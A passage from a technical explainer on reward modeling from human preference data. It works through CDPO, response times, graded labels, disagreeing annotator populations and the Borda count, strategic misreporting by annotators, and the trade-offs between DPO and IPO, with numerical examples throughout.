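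Whitfill and Slocum then tested how well each method's reward differences matched the payments for pairs that neither method had trained on. The mean squared error was 56 percent lower for CDPO than for ordinary DPO, which had learned from the choices alone. The payments therefore contain a learnable pattern that DPO didn't recover. But CDPO had trained on payments, so it would probably predict them better than DPO even if they were a poor measure of reward. DPO also had only single choices to learn from, so the result can't show how well repeated choices would have predicted the payments.

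A second argument against the Bradley–Terry model is that the payments don't follow a logistic distribution. But the distribution of payments describes how they vary from pair to pair, and it depends on which responses the researchers happened to collect. The logistic curve in the softmax rule describes how choices vary on a single pair, so the observation doesn't count against the model.

### What training on payments changed

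Whitfill and Slocum's most direct test used two models that differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred overall. CDPO favored a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the other in 90 percent of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83 percent. When the two methods disagreed, in 48 cases, CDPO's pick was acceptable in 44 and DPO's in 16, which implies that the labeler was indifferent in 12. CDPO was right in 32 of the other 36. This is better evidence than the 56 percent figure because labelers judged whole models instead of pricing each improvement, though the same people supplied both kinds of judgment.

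Another experiment used a reward model as the annotator. CDPO received the exact reward differences, while DPO received only their signs. DPO was therefore learning from a deterministic annotator, which always chooses the response with the higher reward, so its choice frequencies don't reflect the size of the difference. CDPO ended with a 50 percent higher average reward than DPO. This shows how useful exact magnitudes are, but not whether a softmax annotator's choices could have supplied them.

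In the last experiment, the researchers trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on the human payments.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response favored | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
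| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO was less accurate on style and somewhat more accurate on substance, as expected if payments direct training toward the improvements that matter. But both models were close to chance overall, and the paper gives no error bars for these figures. The results also varied widely with the KL weight. At 0.01, CDPO favored the preferred response 65 percent of the time, while at 0.25 both methods did so only 34 percent of the time.

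### Response times

People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, so an annotator's response time is further evidence about how much better one option is. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) starts from the fact that, without assumptions about the noise, choice frequencies don't even reveal which option is better.

Suppose an annotator perceives the difference between A and B as +0.5 on 60 percent of occasions and as −2 on the other 40 percent. The annotator picks A more often, but the average difference is −0.5, so B is better. Response times can reveal this if larger perceived differences lead to faster decisions, because the annotator will then choose A slowly and B quickly.

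Their condition requires that for every time limit, the annotator picks A within the limit at least as often as B. Since people choose faster when they perceive a larger difference, differences above any given size must then favor A at least as often as B. The average difference therefore can't favor B, whatever the shape of the noise. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, standard models of choice in economics and psychology always produce data that meet a condition of this kind. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, response times can even be used to predict choice frequencies for new pairs.

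Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2017) cite studies in which people took longer to choose between lotteries with similar utilities, but their model predicts that people won't spend valuable time on choices that don't matter. An annotator may therefore decide quickly because they strongly prefer one answer or because the choice isn't worth the effort. Reading two long medical answers also takes longer than noticing a spelling error, whichever difference matters more.

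*ResponseRank* uses response times more cautiously, by comparing them only within groups such as the choices of a single annotator. It ranks the choices in a group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger gaps for the faster ones. For two choices with predicted gaps s₁ and s₂, where the first was faster, the loss is

−log[exp(s₁)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1)] − log[exp(s₂)/(exp(s₂) + 1)].

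With s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1 the loss is 0.72, and with the values swapped it is 1.53. The standard loss is 0.44 either way. If a group contains only one choice, the method reduces to the standard loss.

On simulated data, *ResponseRank* matched the accuracy of the standard method with 61 to 83 percent as many comparisons. It also better predicted the relative sizes of the gaps in reward, which the researchers could check because they had set the true rewards. Real response times in MultiPref, a dataset of judgments by 227 crowdworkers, were a much poorer signal of preference strength, perhaps because the recorded time also included writing justifications and rating several qualities.

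Ranking pairs by how much annotators agreed worked best. Each pair in MultiPref had four judgments, and this ranking raised the score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 3 percentage points. Agreement is a choice frequency measured across people, so this result suggests that frequencies contain useful information about strength of preference even when the exact curve relating the two is unknown. But the benchmark tests whether the reward model picks the right response, so a higher score doesn't show that the reward gaps are the right size.

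### Graded labels

Many developers already ask annotators how much better the chosen response is. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 team collected four grades, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". In training, the team treated the top two grades alike and discarded the rest.

Liu, Pan and colleagues propose converting each grade into a choice frequency. For example, annotators would use "slightly better" to mean that 75 percent of people would prefer the response. The training loss then counts the label as three quarters of a win and one quarter of a loss, so the best-fitting reward gap for a pair with that label is log 3, or about 1.1. Liu, Pan and colleagues assume that the grades are right on average, even if individual annotators misjudge what others prefer.

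The inferred gap depends heavily on what percentage the grade's wording is taken to mean. In the paper's experiments, the corresponding grade stands for 80 percent, which gives a gap of 1.4. A plain-language summary of the paper's 2025 version uses 60 percent as an example, which gives a gap of 0.4. The problem with the spelling error also applies here, because the grade stands for a frequency. An annotator who follows the guideline should give the top grade both to the version without the error and to the accurate medical advice, because nearly everyone would prefer each one.

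In the experiments, the researchers took preference probabilities from a reward model and randomly rounded each one to an available grade, keeping the average correct. When ties were the only intermediate grade, for example, a probability of 0.8 became a tie 40 percent of the time and a clear win 60 percent of the time. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, a small Llama model's accuracy rose from 76.7 percent with two grades to 80.2 percent with three and 81.0 percent with five. The rounding ensured that these simulated grades were right on average, but human grades may not be. When *ResponseRank* used the grades that people had given in MultiPref, "slightly" or "clearly" better, the score on RewardBench 2 rose by only 0.6 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

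## Populations of annotators who disagree

Preference datasets usually combine labels from many people, and developers usually train one reward model on all the labels, ignoring who gave each one. The choice frequency for a pair then depends on how many annotators favor each response and how consistently each annotator chooses.

### Vote shares that look like reward differences

Suppose all annotators are deterministic and 60 percent of them prefer response A to response B. A gets 60 percent of the labels, and standard training fits a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. This gap is the log-odds of A's vote share, so it is the same whether A's supporters find it slightly or vastly better.

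A population of deterministic annotators can match a softmax annotator on every pair. Suppose 1,000 of them rank three responses as follows:

| Ranking, best first | Annotators |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 617 |
| A, C, B | 227 |
| B, A, C | 109 |
| C, A, B | 37 |
| B, C, A | 5 |
| C, B, A | 5 |

Of these 1,000 annotators, 881 prefer A to B, 731 prefer B to C and 953 prefer A to C. A softmax annotator with rewards of 3, 1 and 0 for A, B and C and β = 1 would choose with the same frequencies. A developer who fits a softmax model with β = 1 would therefore infer a reward gap of 2 between A and B and 1 between B and C, even though the 617 annotators who rank the responses A, B, C might think B is nearly as good as A or hardly better than C.

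Other populations don't choose like any single softmax annotator, even if every member is one. Suppose β = 1, half the annotators have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half find all three equally good. The pooled log-odds are 0.80 for A over B and 0.80 for B over C. For a single softmax annotator, the log-odds for A over C would be the sum of these, 1.60, but the pooled value is 1.05.

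Pooled labels can also form a cycle when no individual's preferences do. If three equal groups of deterministic annotators rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the labels. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split a reward model's excess loss into two parts. The first arises because the model's internal representation treats different responses as the same, and the second because no single set of rewards fits all the comparisons. A more detailed representation reduces the first part but can increase the second, since it separates responses whose comparisons form cycles. In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

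### A weak majority against a strong minority

Suppose 51 percent of annotators prefer A by 0.1 units of reward and the other 49 percent prefer B by 5. B's average reward is therefore about 2.4 higher than A's. If the annotators are deterministic, A gets 51 percent of the labels, and training on those labels gives A a slightly higher reward than B.

If they are softmax annotators with β = 1, members of the majority are close to flipping a coin. They pick A 52.5 percent of the time, while members of the minority pick B 99.3 percent of the time. A's share of the labels is

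0.51 × 0.525 + 0.49 × 0.007 = 0.27.

Training then gives B the higher reward, by 0.99. That is the right direction, but less than half of the true average gap.

Training on softmax labels can also favor the wrong response. The softmax curve flattens as the reward gap between two responses grows, so an annotator with a gap of 10 gives almost the same labels as one with a gap of 5.

| Population | Better on average | A's share, deterministic | A's share, softmax |
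|---|---|---|---|
| 51% prefer A by 0.1, 49% prefer B by 5 | B, by 2.40 | 51% | 27% |
| 10% prefer A by 10, 90% prefer B by 0.5 | A, by 0.55 | 10% | 44% |
| Everyone prefers B by 0.24 | B, by 0.24 | 0% | 44% |

If annotators follow the softmax rule, A gets 44 percent of the labels both when a tenth of them strongly prefer it and when everyone slightly prefers B. A is better on average in the first population and B in the second, but the two can't be told apart from pooled labels, however many are collected. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this problem arises for any response curve that isn't a straight line, even with only two responses to one prompt.

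### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed or the day of the week. In the paper's model, the annotator chooses deterministically once the context is fixed, so the probability that a response is chosen is the share of contexts in which it wins. Thurstone's model is the special case in which the context consists of a normally distributed disturbance for each response.

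A reward model trained in the standard way on pooled labels provably ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response is preferred to each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a model that can give each response any reward. The term comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century.

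*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, a small change to one response's reward can't reduce the loss any further. For each response i, this requires

average over j of σ(r_i − r_j) = average over j of P(i over j).

The right side is the Borda count, if we count a response's comparison with itself as a tie. The left side compares r_i with the same list of rewards for every i and rises with r_i, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher fitted reward. Zermelo had already derived this equation for data that follow his model, but the ranking result holds for any choice probabilities for which the loss has a minimum.

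In the next example, the annotators are deterministic and belong to two groups.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 60% of annotators | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Reward for 40% of annotators | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Borda count, against the other two | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Fitted reward | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

A has the highest average reward, and annotators prefer it to each alternative in 60 percent of the labels. B still gets the highest fitted reward, because annotators always prefer B to C but prefer C to A 40 percent of the time. If the developer left C out of the data, A's fitted reward would be 0.41 higher than B's.

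A would also come first if the developer replaced the labels on each pair with the majority's choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that many developers do this, treating disagreement as noise. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win.

The Borda count tends to favor responses that most people find acceptable over responses that divide them, which is sometimes the better choice. If the larger group gave B a reward of 0.9 instead of 0.2, every label would stay the same, but B's average reward would be 0.74, above A's 0.60. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of average rewards from such comparisons.

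They also find that the fitted order matches the order of average rewards if the context disturbs each response's reward independently and with the same distribution. This holds for all but some unusual distributions. Momentary lapses of judgment might meet this condition, but lasting disagreements often don't. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. The minority who need the grants would benefit greatly from the information, but training on pooled labels teaches the chatbot to provide less of it.

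Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context using Anthropic's preference data, in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
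|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard training | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious distributional model | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model predicts a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. It can learn this distribution without knowing the context, because a response that annotators disagree about will lose to some weak responses and beat some strong ones. The cautious version scores each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalizes responses that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. Without this scoring rule, the same model preferred the harmful response 32.1 percent of the time, so detecting disagreement didn't help without a way to resolve it.

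### How far the outcome can fall short of the average

*Distortion of AI Alignment* measures how much average reward the developer can lose when users disagree. It assumes that each user follows the softmax rule with their own rewards between 0 and 1, and that all users have the same β. As before, distortion compares the best achievable average reward with the trained policy's average reward, here in the worst case over all populations.

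If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many responses. Without a KL penalty, the distortion of standard training is at most the square of this number.

| β | Lower bound for any method | Upper bound for standard training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

The lower bound comes from an example in which a small minority has strong preferences. Let β = 5, and suppose about 20 percent of users give one special response a reward of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining users give the special response 0 and every other response 0.1. Users then split evenly on every pair, so the labels can't be used to identify the special response. Its average reward is 0.20, while each of the others averages 0.08. With hundreds of responses to choose from, a developer who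 guesses will almost always pick one of the others.

The guarantees are better for users who choose less precisely (low β) because the curve relating a response's advantage to its probability of being chosen is nearly straight over a small range. A response's share of the labels then rises almost in proportion to its average advantage. As β grows, the labels approach a simple vote count and the bounds grow without limit.

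Limiting how far the policy can move from the reference model can make standard training much worse, with distortion that grows exponentially in β. When users disagree, one set of rewards can't match every choice frequency, so training fits the most common comparisons at the expense of rare ones. If most comparisons involve a response that the reference model almost never produces, the limit forces the policy to choose between other responses, whose relative rewards are badly wrong.

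*Distortion of AI Alignment* finds that Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem. The method looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy within the same distance of the reference model, and it does this without fitting rewards. Its worst-case distortion is no higher than the lower bound that holds for every method. Like the earlier distortion results, these bounds describe worst cases and depend on where zero lies on the utility scale.

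### Annotators who exaggerate

Annotators who know that developers will pool their labels may have a reason to misreport their preferences. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues analyze a trained model that repeatedly chooses between two options. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the model faces the same mix of questions as in training, and that it chooses with the probabilities of the fitted softmax rule. Under these assumptions, RLHF on anonymous labels gives each person the same average reward as picking a random annotator for each question and following that annotator's choice.

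This lottery is strategyproof for deterministic annotators, meaning that none of them can gain by lying. An annotator's label matters only if the lottery draws that annotator, and a false label would then select the option they like less.

Softmax annotators can gain by exaggerating. With β = 1, an annotator who prefers A by 1 picks it 73 percent of the time. If the annotator acts as if the gap were 5, they pick A 99.3 percent of the time, which makes the trained model more likely to choose A. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that more exaggeration always helps the annotator, up to the limit of always picking the preferred option. If everyone always picked their preferred option in the example with a 51 percent majority, A's share of the labels would rise from 27 percent to 51 percent, and the labels would no longer contain any information about strength of preference.

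Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may gain by misreporting even when their choices are deterministic, because voters can manipulate the Borda count. In the example with two groups, the larger group wants A, but B has the highest fitted reward. If the larger group's members falsely label C as better than B, B's Borda count falls from 0.70 to 0.40, C's rises to 0.50, and A wins with 0.60. Lying has no downside for them if the policy always produces the top response. It would have one in the lottery, because the model would sometimes pick C over B when those were the only options.

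Whether RLHF is strategyproof for deterministic annotators therefore depends on how the policy uses the fitted rewards. With a weak KL penalty, training moves the policy toward the response with the highest fitted reward, and Wojtowicz and colleagues' result no longer applies.

A strategyproof procedure can also produce a low average reward. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the lottery can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best average reward when a majority with weak preferences opposes a minority with strong ones. They found only limited losses in data on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot responses, because such conflicts didn't generally arise. But they estimated how strongly people felt by fitting the softmax rule to each participant's choices, so the finding is reassuring only if consistent choices indicate strong preferences.

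### What identities and repeated labels add

If responses A and B each get half the labels, all the annotators may be indifferent, or half may firmly prefer A and half B. A developer can tell these cases apart by having each annotator judge the pair twice, because only indifferent annotators will often contradict themselves. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that when reward is modeled as a weighted sum of features, and under some further conditions, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the full distribution of annotator types.

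With many repeated labels from each annotator, the developer can apply the softmax rule to each person separately. In the example with a 51 percent majority, members of the majority pick A with log-odds of 0.1 and members of the minority with log-odds of −5. Averaging these log-odds over everyone gives −2.4, the correct average gap. Standard training averages the choice probabilities before taking the log-odds, which gives −0.99.

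Developers who can group annotators into types may need fewer repetitions. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that if every type of annotator labels every pair, a developer can use the labels to train a policy directly for average reward. But with more than three types, any loss function that reliably does this must discard every pair on which the types disagree.

A short calculation explains why unanimous labels can be enough. If softmax annotators with β = 1 judge a pair independently, then

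P(all pick A) / P(all pick B) = exp(the sum of their reward gaps).

For two annotators with gaps of 0.1 and −5, the probability that both choose the first response is 0.0035, and the probability that both choose the second is 0.47. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is −4.9, the sum of the gaps. Deterministic annotators who disagree never give unanimous labels, so this method gets no information from them. Even softmax annotators are rarely unanimous when there are many types. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* therefore also suggests training a separate reward model for each type and relabeling the data with the average of their rewards. This requires training and storing several models.

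Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, reduces that burden by building each person's reward model from a few shared reward functions, so adding a new person requires only a new set of weights. The personal reward models form a jury that ranks candidate responses, and a voting rule chosen openly by the developer determines which response is picked. Freedman has tested the method only with simulated annotators. Because the vote uses only rankings, it discards any information in the personal reward models about the strength of preferences.

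Even if the developer knows who made each choice and can repeat every comparison without limit, the choices don't reveal the size of each person's reward gap. If annotators are deterministic, the developer learns each person's ranking but can't tell whether a minority's strong preference outweighs a majority's weak one. If they follow the softmax rule, the developer learns only β times each person's reward gap. The minority that picks B 99.3 percent of the time may have a gap of 5 and a β of 1, or a gap of 0.1 and a β of 50. On average, A is worse by 2.4 if the gap is 5 but better by 0.002 if it is 0.1. *Distortion of AI Alignment* avoids this ambiguity by assuming that everyone has the same β, but the developer can't test that assumption with repeated choices.

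The developer also has to decide how to combine people's rewards. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* compares a response that gives everyone a reward of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but multiplying people's rewards instead of averaging them favors the first. Preference data can't determine which rule the developer should use.

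## What finite datasets reveal and what reward models make of them

Most of the results so far assume that a developer knows how often annotators choose each response. The usual dataset doesn't contain this information, because annotators judge each pair only once. A record that A beat B looks the same whether the annotator would choose A 51 percent of the time or always. To learn the size of a reward gap, a reward model has to draw on other pairs that it treats as similar.

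### Learning magnitudes from similar pairs

Sun and colleagues contrast preference datasets with Chatbot Arena, where users compare whole language models. Chatbot Arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, enough to estimate a separate score for each model. A preference dataset typically has only N/2 comparisons among N responses, but estimating a separate reward for each response takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

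A reward model can estimate the size of a reward gap even when annotators judge each pair only once, because it computes rewards from features of the text. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 different pairs in which one response has an extra correct fact, and annotators choose that response 731 times. A model that computes reward from the number of correct facts treats these labels as 1,000 judgments of the same gap. The best fit gives the extra fact a reward of 1.

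A deterministic annotator could produce the same 731 choices. Suppose the annotator also cares about tone, which the model's features don't capture, and in 269 pairs the response with fewer facts has a much better tone. The model again fits a gap of 1, which now measures how well the extra fact predicts the choice. With a feature for tone, the model could predict all 1,000 labels and would fit much larger gaps. Gaps fitted to single labels therefore depend on both what the reward model can represent and how annotators choose.

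Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, a neural reward model can recover the true gaps if annotators follow the softmax rule and reward is a smooth function of the text's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. When the embedding is long, the bound on the error shrinks very slowly as labels are added. With ten numbers and a reward function of smoothness 2 (roughly, two bounded derivatives), halving the bound can take about 4,000 times as many labels. With 100 numbers it can take more than 10³⁰ times as many, and language models' embeddings have thousands of numbers. Reward models that learn from realistic datasets must therefore benefit from some simpler structure in the rewards.

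Reward estimates can improve slowly with more data, even in small problems. Pukdee and colleagues trained a small network on simulated softmax choices among 16 items with rewards between −1 and 1. Increasing the number of labels from 128 to 131,072 reduced the typical error in the rewards from 0.24 to 0.10. If the error had shrunk in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels, it would have fallen by a factor of 32 instead of 2.5. The average error in the choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. For simulated choices that no Bradley–Terry model could match, the average error in the choice probabilities was still 6.6 points with the largest dataset.

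### How much one label reveals

Suppose the features do allow a model to pool labels on the same gap. The number of labels it needs depends on the annotator's precision. Let d be the gap and p = σ(βd) the probability that a softmax annotator picks the better response. If the annotator picks it, the log-probability of the label is log p, and its slope with respect to d is β(1 − p). If the annotator picks the worse response, the log-probability is log(1 − p) and the slope is −βp. The Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown number, is the average of the squared slope:

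p · β²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) · β²p² = β²p(1 − p).

With n independent labels and a known β, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(nβ²p(1 − p)).

For a fixed gap d, raising β increases β² because choice probabilities respond more sharply to the gap, but it decreases p(1 − p) because the annotator makes fewer mistakes. Eventually p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than β² grows. Setting the derivative of their product to zero gives x(2p − 1) = 2, where x = βd. The product is largest at x ≈ 2.4, where the annotator picks the better response about 92 percent of the time.

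The table illustrates this for a gap of 1. Its last column gives the number of labels needed for a standard error of 0.1.

| β | Chance that one label gives the right order | Information per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0025 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.44 | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | 22,000 |
| 20 | above 99.999% | 0.0000008 | 120 million |

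A developer who only wants the order should prefer the most precise annotator. But for measuring the gap, an annotator with β = 10 is almost as uninformative as one with β = 0.1. Even the figure of 22,000 is optimistic, because the annotator makes only one mistake on average in that many labels. About 37 percent of the time the annotator would make none, and the labels would then put no upper limit on the gap.

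Even when developers can't change the annotator, they can choose which pairs of responses the annotator compares. For a fixed β, the information p(1 − p) is greatest when the two responses are equally good. Sun and colleagues derive an error bound for reward gaps that contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), and they recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

The developer can also use close pairs to measure a large gap. At β = 1, measuring a gap of 10 directly with a standard error of 1 takes about 22,000 labels. If the developer has four intermediate responses that divide the gap into five steps of 2, about 240 labels spread evenly over the steps give the same precision. This reduction in labels depends on the softmax assumption that log-odds add along a chain.

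### Telling a gap of 11 from a gap of 9

In the earlier risky-action example, the best decision depended on whether a win was worth 11 or 9 more than the safe outcome. The table shows roughly how many labels a developer who knows β needs to tell these two gaps apart with a 5 percent chance of error either way.

| β | Better outcome chosen, gap of 11 | Better outcome chosen, gap of 9 | Labels needed |
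|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52.7% | 52.2% | 110,000 |
| 0.1 | 75.0% | 71.1% | 1,400 |
| 0.24 | 93.3% | 89.7% | 600 |
| 1 | 99.998% | 99.988% | 50,000 |
| 2 | above 99.999% | above 99.999% | 200 million |

At β = 1, the developer would expect about one reversal in 50,000 comparisons if the gap is 11 and six if it is 9, so the conclusion depends on a handful of labels. A few accidental clicks would outnumber the informative mistakes. At β = 0.1, a few accidental clicks among 1,400 labels would hardly matter.

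### Rewards that grow without limit

When every label on a pair favors the same response, the standard loss keeps falling toward zero as the fitted reward gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

This is why a finite fit requires a chain of recorded wins from any response to any other, as described earlier. If some group of responses won every comparison with responses outside it, raising all the group's rewards by the same amount would lower the loss on those comparisons without changing the loss on the others. Training could always improve the fit by raising those rewards further.

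With one label per pair, softmax annotators can cause the same problem. Suppose a softmax annotator with β = 1 compares each pair once among three responses with rewards 3, 1 and 0. About 94 percent of the time, the three labels are consistent with a ranking, and the fitted gaps are infinite. The other 6 percent of the time, the labels form a cycle, and the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. In neither case does the model recover the true gaps of 2 and 1, unless it also learns from other pairs.

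In practice, training stops before rewards become infinite, and the stopping point sets their scale. If a reward gap starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to the slope of the loss, it reaches 2.2 after 10 units of training time, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. These values don't depend on the annotator's true gap, and each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3.

A penalty on large rewards also produces a finite gap. If the developer adds (c/2)d² to the loss for a pair whose labels all agree, the fitted gap d is 1.6 for c = 0.1, 3.4 for c = 0.01 and 5.2 for c = 0.001. Knox and colleagues note that changing β is normally equivalent to rescaling the rewards, but may not be when the loss contains other terms. With c = 0.1, for instance, assuming β = 10 instead of 1 raises the fitted probability of choosing the better response from 84 to 99.5 percent.

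The ratios between fitted gaps can be just as arbitrary. Suppose a reward model multiplies a single feature by a learned weight, and the feature differs by 1 in one pair and by 3 in another. If a deterministic annotator prefers the response with more of the feature both times, the second fitted gap is three times the first because of how the model represents text, regardless of how much the annotator cares about either improvement.

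Pukdee and colleagues also trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, using fixed embeddings from a Llama model. The average margins, or differences in reward between two responses, ranged from 8.8 to 11.3. If margins were log-odds, a margin of 9 would mean about one wrong prediction in 8,100, but the models ranked only 74 to 82 percent of test pairs correctly. Another reward model labeled the test pairs, so some of the errors may reflect disagreement between label sources, but margins this large are still poor estimates of log-odds.

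### Why the KL penalty stops working

DPO trains the policy directly on the labels, so an unbounded reward gap becomes an unbounded change in the policy. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue that this undermines the KL penalty. With a KL weight of λ, a fitted reward gap of d between responses A and B shifts the policy's log-odds of A over B by d/λ. If every label favors A, d is infinite and the policy never produces B, however large λ is.

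Small samples make unanimous labels likely even when people disagree. Azar and colleagues use the example of a response that 80 percent of people prefer. Three independent labels will all favor it 51 percent of the time, and a single label always makes the preference look unanimous. They also argue that RLHF with a separate reward model is less affected, because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps the differences between its rewards too small to fit the labels perfectly. DPO has no separate reward model to regularize, though developers can still stop training early.

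Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces log-odds with choice probabilities. The policy maximizes its average probability of beating a response drawn from a fixed distribution μ, minus λ times the KL divergence. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty is always weighed against a finite quantity.

For two responses that μ produces equally often, IPO shifts the policy's log-odds by (q − 0.5)/λ, where q is the share of labels that favor A and λ is the KL weight. DPO shifts them by log(q/(1 − q))/λ. The table gives the resulting probability of A when the reference model produces both responses equally often. Some columns use KL weights of 1 for DPO and 0.216 for IPO, which make the two methods agree when q is 80 percent. The other columns use weights ten times as large.

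| Labels favoring A | DPO | IPO | DPO, ten times the KL weight | IPO, ten times the KL weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 61% | 51% | 51% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 53% | 53% |
| 99% | 99% | 91% | 61% | 56% |
| 100% | 100% | 91% | 100% | 56% |

In training, IPO uses a squared loss. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, writes the loss for each label as

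(λ log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − λ log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) − 1/2)².

For each label, IPO's squared loss pushes the difference between the two log-ratios toward 1/(2λ), penalizing overshooting as much as falling short. The survey also mentions a synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO didn't. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes IPO's regularization to this squared loss, and notes that nothing comparable restrains the policy that minimizes the DPO loss.

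### What IPO gives up

Azar and colleagues object that log-odds give small increases in preference probability near certainty as much weight as large ones near an even split. Going from 99 to 99.6 percent adds about as much as going from 50 to 73 percent. If annotators follow the softmax rule with a constant β, the two increases represent equal amounts of reward, and a developer with accurate frequencies would want to count them equally. With only one label per comparison, or with annotators who are more careful on some prompts, the extra log-odds may not reflect any extra reward.

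IPO doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, but it replaces the reward scale with its own, which is a response's average probability of winning against responses from μ. Suppose μ produces A, B and C equally often, their rewards are 3, 1 and 0, and ties count as half a win. With a softmax annotator at β = 1, their average win probabilities are 0.78, 0.45 and 0.27. The gap between A and B is 1.8 times the gap between B and C, close to the true ratio of 2 between the reward gaps. With a deterministic annotator, the probabilities are 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, so the two gaps are equal, and they would be equal for any rewards in the same order.

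The steps also depend on which responses the developer samples. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) therefore treats the sampling distribution as a separate part of the IPO problem. If 80 percent of the samples are C, 10 percent are A and 10 percent are B, the deterministic annotator's win probabilities for A, B and C become 0.95, 0.85 and 0.40. The step from B to A is now 0.10, less than a quarter of the 0.45 step from C to B, even though the rewards and labels have not changed.

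Others question whether bounding the shift is enough. Two months after Azar and colleagues first posted their paper in October 2023, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argued that KL regularization fails in both DPO and IPO. Training with either method on Anthropic's preference data significantly lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. The paper's own method, which adds a separate term to keep the policy near the reference model, maintained performance. These lower scores are a different problem from infinite gaps. IPO's loss restrains the policy on the responses in the preference data, which may do little to preserve its answers to mathematics problems.

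Another remedy is to replace the KL divergence penalty with χ² divergence. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, later work did this and proved that the resulting algorithm, unlike standard DPO, is robust to over-optimization. The χ² divergence grows much faster when a policy favors responses that the reference model rarely produces. For example, if a response's probability rises from 0.001 to 1, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the χ² divergence is 999. A finite penalty of either kind still can't offset an infinite reward gap, so the change helps when the estimated rewards are finite but wrong.

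### Training only for order

Sun and colleagues question whether reward models need to predict choice probabilities, since ranking responses correctly is enough to select the best one. They propose an ordinary classifier that predicts whether an individual response was chosen or rejected, with its log-odds used as the reward.

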